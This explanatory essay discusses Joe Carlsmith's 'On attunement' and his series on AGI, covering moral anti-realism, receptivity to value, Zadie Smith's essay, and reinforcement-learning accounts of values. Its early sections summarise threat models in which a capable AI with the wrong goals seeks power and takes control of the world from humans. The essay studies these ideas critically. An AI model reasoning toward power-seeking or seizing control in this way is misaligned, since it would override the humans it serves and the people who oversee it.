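# Joe Carlsmith's "On attunement": a receptive way of knowing what matters

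## The essay, its series and its vocabulary

In his essay *On attunement*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that people learn what matters partly through a receptive openness to the world, and that this openness doesn't fit well with the usual descriptions of either factual knowledge or desire. He supports this with literary passages and reports of his own experience, and no experiment tests the claim.

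Carlsmith is a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford. When he wrote the essay, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving. His staff page there lists the existential risk from power-seeking AI and the computational capacity of the brain among his research topics. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to a biographical page from Forethought, a research organization, he works at Anthropic on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have.

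The essay, dated 25 March 2024, is the ninth in a series of ten. In the series introduction, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or share it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.) He says these questions are old, but that powerful AI will force people to face them in new ways. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he described the series as more of a meditation than a linear argument, then picked out one thread running through most of it.

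Carlsmith worries that the series, being philosophy, will encourage people to argue about AI in terms of grand ideology when what matters most is which concrete predictions are true. If advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone, people can object without much philosophy, whether they are fundamentalist Christians or solipsists. He told the Stanford students that the problem is fundamentally the technical one of building AI systems, understanding them and predicting what they will do. Agreeing or disagreeing with *On attunement* therefore doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

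### From mistrust to control

The series responds to a way of thinking about AI that Carlsmith associates above all with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the worry that AI could wipe out humanity. The worry concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the aims or values that their makers, or humanity, would want. In Yudkowsky's view, a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims would take control of the world to pursue them, and people would be in the way. Carlsmith shares the concern, and says that Yudkowsky and others who think along similar lines first got him worried, but he examines the philosophy underneath it.

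In the lecture, Carlsmith reduced that philosophy to two premises, naturalism and moral anti-realism. By naturalism he mainly means that goodness is not fundamental to reality, as it would be if a perfect God had made everything. By moral anti-realism he means that what is valuable for an agent depends on that agent's own attitudes, whereas moral realists hold that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes.

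Suppose an agent wants only paperclips. Paperclips are its terminal goal, which it wants for its own sake, while wire and factories are instrumental goals, which it wants as means. The agent can still reflect on its values. It can ask whether some other bent piece of metal counts as a paperclip, much as a human philosopher asks whether a person's distance in space or time affects how much that person matters, and both may reach conclusions they did not expect. But on the anti-realist view, no amount of reflection will lead the agent to care about human welfare, because its reflection starts from what it already cares about. Carlsmith contrasts this with mathematics, where most people would expect advanced alien civilizations to agree with us. He also gives the example of a chess engine, which goes on playing chess however strong it becomes. Writers on AI risk call this independence of intelligence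 from goals the orthogonality thesis.

Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, finds the realists' replies weak. Some realists place moral truth entirely outside nature, where it has no effect on anything. Human intuitions, which nature produced, would then match the truth only by luck, and humans would be no better placed to know the good than the paperclip-lover is. If reason can instead somehow detect moral truth, intelligent AIs should come to agree with us about ethics as they would about mathematics, and Yudkowsky bets that they won't. A realist might also say that the AIs will learn the moral truth and not care about it, but this is little more comforting than Yudkowsky's own view. Carlsmith is still drawn to realism. He writes that his deepest experiences of morality seem to him like perceptions of something already there, and *On attunement* returns to that observation.

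Naturalism and anti-realism together lead to what Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence itself. Shallow atheism only denies that a good God exists, so a shallow atheist may still trust evolution, tradition or markets to produce good outcomes, or expect smarter beings to be morally better. A deep atheist expects none of this by default because, on this view, nature is indifferent, minds are products of nature, and making a mind smarter only makes it more effective at pursuing whatever aims it happens to have.

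Part of the mistrust rests on a rough argument about probability. Of all the ways to arrange the matter in a room, a few are good (happy people, say), a few are bad, and nearly all are neither. Without evidence that something steers toward the good, one should expect an arrangement that is neither. Carlsmith says that this argument is far from rigorous. It depends on one's ethics, since for anyone who thinks that goodness is the absence of suffering, most arrangements of matter are fine. Evidence can also quickly override it. Humans, for example, evolved to care about things in their surroundings, which is why there are good things nearby. The mistrust probably comes as much from experience as from argument. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, describes how personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can change a person's stance toward the universe,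 often by changing their instincts rather than their beliefs. This fits Yudkowsky, whose angry essay on the death of his nineteen-year-old brother Carlsmith counts among his most powerful writing.

Carlsmith uses the terms yin and yang to describe what deep atheism does to people, without claiming to follow their traditional meanings. He uses yang for acting and controlling, and yin for receiving and letting go. Anyone who lets go of something they care about has to rely on whatever else will decide the outcome. A deep atheist has very little to rely on, because nature is indifferent, competition favors those who sacrifice goodness for power, and other agents have other values. That leaves one's own control, or control by agents who share one's values. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who concluded that only "a Gardener over the entire universe" could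 keep competition from eroding human values. Yudkowsky expects an AI to reason in much the same way about its own goals, and so to seek power over humans.

Carlsmith notes that, despite all this yang, deep atheists of Yudkowsky's kind are wholly receptive when forming beliefs. They try to take in the facts as they are, and regard even a slight push toward the answer they would like as corruption. Their values, by contrast, come from whatever nature happened to put in their hearts. *On attunement* is largely about whether people can be receptive toward value as well.

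Carlsmith worries about where the drive for control leads. If every capable agent wants to run the universe, then an AI that seizes it is behaving normally and merely has the wrong goals, and a human who seized it for better goals would have done nothing wrong. Carlsmith thinks the twentieth century, and Stalin in particular, should make people much more suspicious of anyone who seeks that kind of control. The same reasoning also sets humans against each other. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that small differences between two sets of values become enormous once someone pursues each of them to the limit. Libertarians and utilitarians may agree on many of today's choices and still want very different universes if they could rearrange every atom. By that logic, as Carlsmith told the students, a superintelligent version of your mother might build a world that is worth no more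 to you than paperclips. Carlsmith still finds some versions of deep atheism plausible, and he doesn't reject the view over these worries, since a claim that could justify frightening behavior may still be true.

His reply starts from ordinary ethics. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is the paperclip-maximizing AI), Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors, even though the money could do more good elsewhere. An all-powerful utilitarian would not leave them alone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms if the aim is as much pleasure as possible, just as they are if the aim is paperclips. Clippy's fault therefore lies in giving no weight to what anyone else wants and respecting no boundaries, as well as in its odd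 taste. Carlsmith argues that humans have long experience of living with people whose values they don't share, and should draw on it in dealing with AIs. He sets limits to this tolerance (nobody may torture people in a backyard) and doesn't think that cooperative norms are enough to secure a good future. After discussing these norms and C. S. Lewis's worries about shaping future people's values, he devotes the next two essays to what he calls green.

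### The five colors

The term "green" comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, a fantasy card game built around five colors. Carlsmith doesn't play the game. He learned about the colors from the writer Duncan Sabien, who uses them to sort human motives and credits much of his understanding to Mark Rosewater, one of the game's designers. In Sabien's version, each color has a goal, a default strategy and typical conflicts with the other colors. In *On green*, Carlsmith keeps the colors but drops most of the system. He uses white for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion.

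Carlsmith has no single word for green. He associates it with nature, tradition, spirituality, humility and health, as well as hippies and Yoda. One of his main examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once calmed a mountain and prevented an earthquake, but he lives plainly in the forest with his goats. He lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off. He teaches his impatient apprentice a lot about herbs but very little magic.

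The scheme isn't a theory of personality backed by data, and Carlsmith admits that he isn't sure why it stuck with him when others didn't. He uses it to point out that two communities lack green. On his account, effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, is white, blue and black, and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky is, at least in theory, blue and black. People in both tend to regard green as a mistake that leads others to accept death or the suffering of wild animals because these are natural. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks green often makes people too modest in what they hope for, and that its defenders have trouble explaining why curing cancer is fine if curing death is wrong. But he fears "green-blindness", in which people who have noticed green's mistakes are unable to see whatever wisdom comes with them.

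### What "On green" had argued

Someone who thinks in terms of the other colors can accommodate green by translating it into white's terms, as a reminder not to trample on the rights and interests of other beings, or into black's, as advice to accept what one is too weak to change. *On green* argues that both translations lose something.

Against the white translation, Carlsmith asks the reader to picture someone casually cutting down a giant ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, and he considers the usual explanations. The forest might yield a vaccine, but that isn't what he has in mind when he looks up at the tree. Other people love the tree, but that doesn't explain why they love it. Animals depend on it, which raises hard questions about whether their lives are good. Perhaps the tree itself has interests, but seeing dignity in it doesn't feel like attributing consciousness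 to it, and talk of its rights seems strained. He uses the word "respect" for what these explanations leave out.

The argument works by elimination, ruling out considerations mostly because they don't come to mind in front of the tree. A defender of the white translation can reply that a consideration may justify an attitude even when no one is thinking of it. Carlsmith's own claim is tentative. He says he has no clear account of this respect and that it may not survive reflection, since it seems to depend on a tree's size, age and charisma, which are arbitrary grounds for moral concern.

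Carlsmith also imagines an emissary arriving from an alien civilization billions of years old. It makes sense to fear its power, consider its moral claims and ask how far its values resemble ours. But he thinks someone who did only these things would still be missing an interest in understanding the visitor on its own terms and perhaps learning from its judgment of us. His model is a respectful child with a backbone who knows that some adults are dangerous, so he is not recommending that we trust the visitor.

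His case against the black translation is stronger, because it rests on pleasures that most people know. People choose receptivity even when they could have control, as when they surf, dance with a partner who leads, or let a piece of music carry them along, so it can't be only a way of coping with weakness. Carlsmith describes love as needing someone outside yourself who can surprise you and look back at you. He concludes that a civilization able to control nearly everything could lose things it values, and he asks what love becomes if you can design your lover. He still expects a good future with that much control to be far better overall than the present.

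A standard objection to green is that it infers how things ought to be from how they are. Carlsmith takes this seriously. Everything real is part of nature, including styrofoam and logging, so "follow nature" cannot decide between any two things a person might actually do. But he adds that deep atheists have a version of the same problem, since they believe that nature is all there is and still take guidance from one part of it, their own hearts. That doesn't vindicate green, though it does make the objection less decisive.

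In the remaining translation, the blue one, green is a warning against acting with too little knowledge. Someone upset by the suffering of wild animals may want to redesign an ecosystem, and the green reply, in blue's terms, is that they don't understand the ecosystem well enough to try. People who defend old customs sometimes argue the same way, citing "Chesterton's fence", the principle that one should find out why a fence is there before taking it down. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling translation and accepts it as a large part of the truth. But if it were the whole truth, a civilization that knew enough would no longer need green. In *On attunement*, Carlsmith tries to say what kind of knowledge such a civilization could still lack.

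## Carlsmith's case for attunement as a way of knowing what matters

Even if people who want to redesign an ecosystem could predict exactly what would happen, including what every animal would eat, how long it would live and how much it would suffer, their predictions wouldn't settle whether the new ecosystem would be better than the old one. Carlsmith thinks that people drawn to green want knowledge as well as caution, and that the kind of knowledge they want most differs from the scientific, predictive kind he associates with blue.

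Rationalists usually divide rationality into forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's goals. Carlsmith thinks this definition leaves out how to get one's terminal goals right. He accepts the rationalists' answer that it already covers intuition, gut feeling, social skill and practical know-how, since someone who overthinks, misreads a friend or falls off a bicycle has fallen short by its standards.

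### Where terminal goals come from

An anti-realist theory of rationality is very useful to someone who already has a goal, because it covers how to weigh evidence, compare plans and gather resources. It is much less useful for deciding which terminal goals to have. One piece of advice is not to base them on a false or incomplete picture of the world. For example, a woman who devotes her life to serving a particular god has reason to reconsider if that god doesn't exist. But if two people agree on all the facts and still want different things, neither is making a mistake according to the theory. Advising them to choose the goals that best promote their goals doesn't help, because it is circular.

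On the usual anti-realist view, terminal goals come from desire. Carlsmith traces this to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions. Red comes first, because desire sets the ends. Black comes second, because people need power to achieve those ends, and blue comes third, because knowledge is a form of power. People can also love knowledge for its own sake, and Carlsmith suspects this better describes many rationalists. But on the anti-realist view, that love is one more desire that another agent might lack.

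On the anti-realist view, morality is also something a person may or may not happen to care about, like paperclips. Agents with different goals do have reasons to trade and keep agreements, but Carlsmith doesn't think this amounts to morality, since a powerful agent may have no such reason to spare people too weak to bargain with it. Many people who care about morality want it to have more authority. They want to tell someone who aims to maximize suffering that he is wrong, not just that they want something else and will fight him over it. They usually look to knowledge for this authority, but if anti-realism is true, knowledge can't provide it.

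Carlsmith thinks the anti-realists are probably right at some level, but he worries that they tell the story too crudely and in the wrong order. In an earlier essay, *Seeing more whole*, he admitted that anti-realists have a harder time explaining what it means to get ethics right. Talking about a concentration camp in terms of what people happen to care about doesn't seem to be enough. He still expected some explanation to be available. He wrote that he would be making a mistake if he stabbed the nearest pencil into his eye, and he doubted that this depends on a separate realm of moral facts.

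### What attunement is

Carlsmith describes attunement roughly as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". A person becomes less concerned with themselves and more present to what is around them. Some part of the world then seems new and full of meaning, though it hasn't changed. He calls this description a gesture at the idea, which he conveys mostly through examples.

Carlsmith's first example comes from Marilynne Robinson's novel *Housekeeping*. On a summer evening, a woman goes out to her garden to dig potatoes. She hears the hollyhocks knocking against the shed, feels the wind lift her hair and gropes under a plant for the potatoes, which are as smooth as eggs. As she walks back to the house, she keeps asking herself what she has seen. Although nothing newsworthy has happened, the garden and her daughters' faces look different from usual, and she stays quiet so as not to lose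 the strangeness. The passage conveys what Carlsmith means very well, but it is fiction, so it can't be evidence that such experiences teach people anything.

Carlsmith thinks that experiences of beauty, spirituality, morality and meaning often involve attunement. He suggests that the wizard Ogion is trying to teach it to his apprentice through silence and the flight of birds. Some of this comes from his earlier essay *On sincerity*, where he described the relief of no longer playing pretend, which felt to him like "coming home" and like a doorway to real life. He compared sincerity to truth-seeking that covers a person's whole agency, not only their beliefs. Attunement extends truth-seeking in a similar way, because it requires people to be as receptive about what matters as a good scientist is about the facts.

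### Joni Mitchell at Tintern Abbey

Carlsmith's main real-life example is *Some Notes on Attunement* (2012), an essay by the novelist Zadie Smith. Smith recalls first hearing the singer Joni Mitchell at college, when she was about twenty, and hardly recognizing the sound as singing. Her friends pitied her. At thirty-three she still hated it. Her husband was playing Mitchell as he drove them to a wedding in Wales, and she begged him to switch it off. She complained that one bit was just "Jingle Bells", and he listened and agreed, though he had never noticed. She wanted to stop at a service station for a sausage roll, but he turned off to see Tintern Abbey, the ruined monastery associated with Wordsworth's poem.

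Smith stood on the grass inside the roofless abbey and looked out at the hills. As she remembers it, the sun came out, her husband quoted some Wordsworth, and she began to hum Mitchell, hardly aware that she was doing it. She didn't yet know that anything had changed. She now avoids listening to Mitchell around other people because she might cry.

This is hard to explain as a gain in information. Smith writes that she didn't come to love Mitchell by learning more about her, by finding out what an open-tuned guitar is, or by making herself listen over and over. Her taste has also changed in those ways, but she says that feels different. For example, she disliked Dostoyevsky until well into her twenties and came to admire him by forcing herself to reread *Crime and Punishment*. In the car, only her husband seems to have learned anything about the music.

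The change also doesn't look like a desire that grew stronger. Smith had no mild liking for Mitchell that could have grown, and she wanted a sausage roll that morning. She did acquire a new desire, but saying so doesn't explain how.

Smith says that the way she listened had changed. Her critical mind was busy with the abbey, so she wasn't defending herself against the music. She takes the word "attunement" from the opening section of Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*, in which a simple man keeps retelling the story of Abraham, whom God ordered to sacrifice his son Isaac. The man tries four versions, each easier to understand than the original, but at the end he understands Abraham no better. Smith reads Kierkegaard as discarding the usual explanations so that his readers will meet the story without their defenses. She adds that loving a record is much less demanding than religious faith.

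A defender of blue could still say that Smith gained a kind of information. Perhaps she can now hear patterns where she used to hear noise, as people do when they learn a foreign language. But Smith also reports joy at what she calls an "almost intolerable beauty", and a person can hear how a song is put together and still dislike it. Her account doesn't let us separate the two changes, because they happened together and she is describing them from memory.

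Smith also wonders whether ignorance made the change possible. She knows a great deal about novels, and her taste in them tends to change gradually. This seems to conflict with Carlsmith, who says that green without blue isn't real attunement. The two are compatible if the knowledge he requires is contact with the thing itself, because Smith had no expertise in music but did have to hear the songs.

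Carlsmith has some sympathy for a complaint about Smith's essay from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. To Grace, Smith seemed to be saying that art forms you don't like at first can be awesome if you lower your boundaries and give them time. Grace wanted Smith to say that people can open themselves so deeply that anything might touch them, and that this is more than crying easily or having another pleasant state of mind. The passage Carlsmith quotes from Grace ends with the single word "Attunement".

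Grace's version is closer to what Carlsmith needs. Smith describes one sudden change in her taste for one singer, which shows that a person can come to value something without choosing to and without studying it. Carlsmith wants to make a similar claim about goodness, and the song is only an analogy for that.

*Seeing more whole* gives an example closer to morality. A man is eating pork chops when a friend tells him about someone who keeps a dog in a metal crate too small for it to roll over in, and who plans to slit its throat and eat it. He is horrified, then remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way. Carlsmith says the man may find that he is just as horrified about the pig, in which case he has learned something about what his heart responds to, or he may feel nothing much. Just by comparing the cases, he can see that his reactions don't match, but not whether he should care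 more about pigs or less about dogs. Someone who believes in attunement would want him to go and look at the pig.

### How attunement differs from belief and desire

Carlsmith had written about these experiences before, as "seeing more deeply", and said they tend to pull him toward realism about value. In them, he seems to receive something from outside himself, as one receives knowledge, but what he receives already has value in it. The anti-realist therefore has to explain the experience using beliefs, desires or both, and Carlsmith thinks the standard version of each explanation misses something.

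The standard advice from blue is to learn the facts, because your true heart is whatever you would care about if you were fully informed. Carlsmith replies that attunement often feels more like realizing something than like changing your mind about it. Facts the person already knew strike them with new intensity. For instance, a woman may know for decades that her parents will die, and then realize it one evening at dinner. A defender of the standard advice could answer that she wasn't fully informed until that evening, because being informed includes grasping the facts vividly. This answer is reasonable, but people also grasp things vividly when they are panicking or infatuated, so it leaves open which vivid moments they should trust.

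In the standard picture from red, desires compete and the strongest wins. If strength settled the matter, Carlsmith says, hunger, lust, pride and fear would have a better claim than attunement to be his true heart, since they can be more intense and come far more often. Yet he trusts attunement more. He compares it to a voice that makes a noisy room go quiet, and that everyone in the room tries to remember afterward. Its authority must therefore come from something besides its intensity. Smith's uncontrollable tears illustrate this poorly, and Robinson's woman with her potatoes is a better example.

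This second contrast works best against a crude version of the desire theory. Few people believe that a smoker who is trying to quit wants the next cigarette deep down just because the craving is strong. A more careful theory would say that people care about some of their cares more than others. Carlsmith offers such a theory himself and thinks something like it may be right in the end. On this theory, certain experiences of caring are his true heart because he simply trusts them more than others and they have a deeper and more lasting effect on what he does.

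Carlsmith also concedes that attunement will probably turn out to be a mixture of blue and red, with the eyes and the heart working together. He doesn't think everyone's core values depend on it, either. So he is not claiming that people have a special moral sense in addition to their ordinary ways of knowing and wanting. He says that if attunement is just the way some people's desires and knowledge work together, that is a very important fact about those people, and one would miss it by trying to work out what they value from facts and cravings.

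The idea of a true heart also implies that the caring was there before the person noticed it. Carlsmith quotes the writer Annie Dillard, who said she had been a bell all her life and never knew it until something struck her. Smith's testimony is mixed. She contrasts herself with Wordsworth, who came back to the abbey after five years and found that his love of the place had matured. The girl who hated Mitchell and the woman who loves her seem to Smith like two people who shared a body. But near the end of her essay she writes that the current between her and Mitchell must always have been there.

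### "Green, therefore"

Carlsmith uses the word "therefore" to show what a person's commitments rest on. Yudkowsky's kind of rationalist starts from desire, therefore seeks power, and therefore seeks knowledge. Carlsmith once suggested to a friend, a committed effective altruist, that effective altruists want their commitment to morality to follow from knowledge. The friend replied that he was committed to morality first, and then to whatever grounds it. Someone like this would treat the failure of a theory of what makes things right as a reason to look for a better one, and would keep trying to do right in the meantime.

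Carlsmith thinks he may be similar, but with green in first place. When something strikes him as important, he asks how to honor it and what exactly he saw. Much of his moral life feels to him like an answer to the first question, and his philosophy is partly an attempt to answer the second. He says his allegiance to what he has seen is greater than his confidence in any account of what grounds it.

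Smith's essay describes a small version of this. When she listens to Mitchell's songs, she feels that she owes a debt to beauty, though she has no theory of how a song could create one. She decides to seek out Mitchell's later, jazz-influenced music and make an effort with it, so she starts studying Mitchell's work after she has already come to love it.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the opposite order. He imagines a robot that values only what is ranked highly in a certain document, which is supposedly in an envelope buried inside Mount Everest. If there is no envelope, the robot has no basis for doing anything. Carlsmith doubts that he is built like this. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, and then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire while on a walk with a friend. They can see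 that the deer wants to be free, and they want that too, so they free it, hurting their hands in the process.

In the same essay he says that some of his interest in Christianity at college, and probably his later interest in moral realism, came from a wish to protect a sense of the world as beautiful and meaningful. This supports what he says about the order of experience and theory, since the experiences stayed with him while the theories came and went. It also means he had a motive for wanting the experiences to be more than feelings.

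Acting on a commitment one can't explain might seem irresponsible, but Carlsmith argues that everyone has to do it. Anti-realists don't have a clear account of what their true hearts are, and realists can't say how anyone would perceive moral truth, yet people still have to decide what to do. He thinks people can love things without first having a theory of how that works, just as they talked about things long before philosophers had a theory of how words refer to them. He accepts that green can be criticized, since he says that knowledge can change his attitude toward it and that no color has to be the foundation for the rest. But he gives no rule for when knowledge should take priority.

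### Primal blue

Carlsmith thinks that attunement also has a side unrelated to value, which begins with ordinary perception. He quotes Grace's line about looking at the sky and not at the light in your eyes, and he takes it to mean that perception is for reaching past raw sensation to the thing itself. Being present in this way helps with prediction. Drivers who are thinking about something else, for example, can miss their exit. But he isn't sure that this presence involves the same kind of knowledge people use to make predictions. From the inside, it feels less like believing a statement and more like getting a grip on something, or like the same old world coming into focus.

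Carlsmith's clearest cases are knowing that you are conscious, that anything exists at all, and that you are one particular being among others. He calls this knowledge "primal blue" because something about it seems animal to him. People know these things before they can put them into words. The knowledge won't help anyone win a bet on a prediction market, since every other forecaster has it too. But people can still find it very strange when they pay attention to it.

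Carlsmith makes a related point about reasoning in his reply to C. S. Lewis, who held that reason can't be a purely natural process. Carlsmith disagrees, pointing out that a theorem-proving program is a physical process that follows the laws of logic. But to check that your own brain does the same, you have to reason. Having a model of yourself as a thing that reasons isn't enough, because someone has to use the model. He calls this "being your soul", a phrase he takes from Grace's piece about Smith. He thinks people have to be their values in the same way, as well as having theories about them.

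These cases give some support to the idea that people can be aware of more than they understand. They don't show that anyone can become aware of value in this way, because knowing that you exist doesn't tell you what is worth caring about. Even the example of consciousness is disputed. Descartes thought that a mind's knowledge of itself was as basic as knowledge gets, while illusionists hold that consciousness, at least as people usually conceive of it, is a kind of illusion. Carlsmith mentions the disagreement but doesn't try to settle it.

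## Whether attunement detects value or only changes preferences

If someone comes home from an evening in the garden caring about something new, they may have noticed a value that was already there, or their preferences may simply have changed. Carlsmith's examples fit both explanations. To choose between them, it helps to ask separately what causes the experience, whether it tracks anything (as a thermometer tracks temperature), and whether people should let it guide their lives. A good answer to the first question may not answer the other two.

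### A brain that learns what to want

The most detailed account of the causes comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which learns over a person's lifetime. A comment on *On attunement*, apparently by Byrnes, uses a similar picture to explain where green comes from.

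The comment starts with a simple artificial agent in which one part predicts the results of possible plans and another part scores those results. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The predicting part corresponds to blue and the scoring part to red. Such an agent seeks power because power raises its scores, cares about morality only if its scoring part happens to rate moral results highly, and has no green. The comment suggests that human brains are close to this, with two differences.

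One difference is that the human scoring part starts out blank or random and keeps changing with experience. In "actor-critic" learning, an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the current situation. These estimates make up the value function. Reward comes from a separate system, which in people is a set of innate drives. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives the examples that eating when hungry is good, while pain and suffocation are bad. *Social drives 1* places the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem and uses "reward" only for a signal in the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it causes reward signals in a hungry mouse.

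Learning consists of correcting the estimates. Suppose a child hears the lid come off a tin, sees a biscuit and eats it, and that eating it produces 10 units of reward. At first the sound and the sight both have a value of 0. After each step, the brain works out how far its estimate was off:

error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

It then adds part of the error, say half, to the old value. (Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less.) The first time, eating the biscuit produces an error of 10, so the value of seeing a biscuit rises to 5. The second time, the sound leads to a sight that is now worth 5, so the value of the sound rises to 2.5. With enough repetition both values approach 10, and the child likes the sound of a lid, though no innate drive is specific to that sound. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, came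 to rate certain patterns of stones highly although nobody had written them into its code. The comment suggests that a hippie can come to see beauty in the cycle of life by the same kind of process.

The other difference is that people can value anything they can think about, including rules, virtues and kinds of experience as well as future states of the world. They can therefore come to value the experiences that change their values.

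This account explains how a person can come to love something without choosing to, and it needs no special moral sense. It also fits Carlsmith's expectation that attunement will turn out to be a mixture of knowledge and desire. It fits less well with the idea that the caring was there all along. Suppose a child loves eating lots of sweets, eats too many, feels sick and goes off them. Perhaps the child's brainstem changed what the child values, or perhaps the child had been mistaken about their own preferences. On the learning account, the first description is the literal one. Someone who believes in a true heart can answer that the child was always going to react this way, just as Dillard's bell was capable of ringing before anything struck it. But having a tendency to acquire a value under certain conditions is not the same as having the value, and the same child tends to acquire many other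 values under other conditions, some of them awful.

The account doesn't show that attunement tracks nothing, since brains also have to learn their true beliefs. But while the world corrects a brain's failed predictions, innate drives correct its failed estimates of value, and evolution shaped those drives for survival and reproduction. Learned values therefore carry a lot of information about what satisfies the drives, which may or may not be information about what is good.

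### Companionate love and the uses of green

A review of *On green*, apparently by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests a simpler explanation, that people who report a "deep connection" to something usually mean companionate love. He says most people feel this love toward their family and community, some toward all of humanity, and a few toward animals, trees or the universe. He links it to the hormone oxytocin, which he thinks evolution added to the brain's reward system so that people would care about babies and families, with love of trees as a side effect. He believes he probably can't feel this love, for genetic reasons, which would explain why Carlsmith's descriptions of green put him off.

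If he is right, green is a preference, and people who lack it aren't making a mistake. Wentworth takes this view of companionate love in *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* He would regard a button that gave him normal oxytocin receptors much as he regards a syringe of heroin. It might be interesting to try, but he would expect it to give him a powerful new thing to pursue at the expense of what he cares about now. He doesn't recommend that other people give up the feeling.

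In the discussion of his earlier post, *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Companionate Love*, a commenter replied that someone who had never felt joy might talk in the same way and would be wrong. The commenter argued that such a person's values already include joy, even though the person has never had any. Another participant was skeptical, because emotions may be part of how a mind is built and there may be many equally good ways to build one. People also disagreed about facts, such as how much love reduces ambition, and the parent of a nine-month-old reported no loss. But settling those facts wouldn't have shown whether the button would reveal an existing value or create a new one.

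The evidence that green is companionate love is thin, mostly one man's report that he lacks the feeling and dislikes green. Another commenter had the same hostile reaction to *On green* but does feel companionate love, and at about four years old insisted on throwing some frozen peas out of the window so that they might have a chance to grow. Even if green is companionate love, a missing receptor doesn't prove that there is nothing to detect. Some color-blind people can't see the difference between ripe and unripe tomatoes, but the difference is real. However, they can confirm it with an instrument, and nobody has an instrument that detects value.

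The review also doubts that people without the feeling need green for any of their other goals. It argues that human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful, and that it would be strange if they went wrong on exactly the things that oxytocin affects. A commenter replied that much of green's usefulness comes from people being limited agents in a world with other minds. People with green habits are more likely to leave an old fence standing until they know what it is for, less likely to go ahead alone with something disastrous, and easier to trust. The habits are worth having even when one can't see their use, because fairly often they have a use one has missed. The commenter thought green would matter much less to a single agent in an otherwise mindless universe.

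Another reader recalled learning to swim as an anxious child, fighting to stay afloat and getting a noseful of water, when the right strategy was to relax and float. Later, the same reader reread a chapter on mathematical logic several times without understanding it, then found that it made sense after a night's sleep. Another commenter described people who kill off a region's wolves, see the deer multiply and resolve to be more careful, but still get it wrong because the environment is even more interconnected than they thought. A skeptic answered that such failures show a lack of skill, though perhaps one that everyone shares. The skeptic added that people often try something by a hopeless method, fail and then declare it beyond human understanding.

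The reply about limited agents is good practical advice, since people can rarely list everything their habits do for them. But it is a version of the blue translation, and a civilization that understood enough would need that advice less. The reply gives people a reason to act as if green were right without showing that attunement detects anything.

### Good as a pattern in the world

Another commenter on *On green* sees no good reason to picture beliefs as large, detailed and about the world but basic values as small and inside the person. People often picture them this way, and the learning account and Wentworth both seem to assume it. Over many years the commenter has learned that one chocolate is better than another, that a certain friendship enriches them, that a theorem is elegant and that some code is well written. They suspect these judgments contain a lot of structure from the outside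 world, much as their belief that they are sitting at a desk does.

This is most convincing for the code. A programmer who admires code is often predicting that it will keep working when someone changes it, and other people can check that prediction. The judgment about chocolate also reflects a real pattern, but the pattern involves the taster's tongue as well as the chocolate, so someone with a different tongue can disagree without being wrong. A judgment can therefore be informative about the world even if no single answer is right for everyone. Whether attunement is more like the programmer's judgment or the taster's depends partly on whether learners with different starting points would come to find the same things good.

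The two participants in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) disagree about whether good is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that many different learners would arrive at because the pattern is really there. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is. He used to believe that anything superhuman at every cognitive task would also be superhuman at morality, but he gave this up for some years because systems like AlphaZero are brilliant at strategy and have no morals. He now thinks that a system can be good at strategy without being moral, but that in practice the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He believes that recent language models have grasped what good is, though they don't reliably act on it. The other participant thinks that neither humans nor language models have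 found any such concept, and that human morals fail badly outside everyday experience.

When they tested the idea on abortion, Davidad said that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight. The other participant objected that it has some weight to many people, and Davidad allowed that people may give it great weight in their own case. Disagreements like this don't refute him, because someone can grasp a concept and still misapply it. He compares this to a calculus student who understands differentiation but gets an exam question wrong. But the language models aren't much evidence for his view either, because they learned from human writing and so didn't start out independent of human views.

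Davidad's confidence returned over a year of talking to language models about goodness, and he grants that this should make some people very suspicious. The other participant replied that brains adapt to whatever they spend time with. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden would develop a taste in them. This is a problem for attunement because long, receptive attention may make things seem richer and more significant whether or not they matter.

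Both participants want people to check their ideas against something outside themselves. But Davidad also says that the truth about good and evil shouldn't reflect what happens in the world, and that the world should try to reflect what is good. If so, checking an ideal isn't like checking a perception, because a mismatch with the world shows that a belief is wrong but doesn't show that an ideal is.

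### Contact with moral facts

Moral realists can say that attunement is contact with independent moral facts. Carlsmith is drawn to this view but doesn't endorse it. Its great advantage is that it explains how people can be wrong about what matters. If goodness exists independently, people can fail to see it, and an addict or a cult member may have lost sight of something real. The view also explains why a glimpse of goodness should have an authority that a craving lacks.

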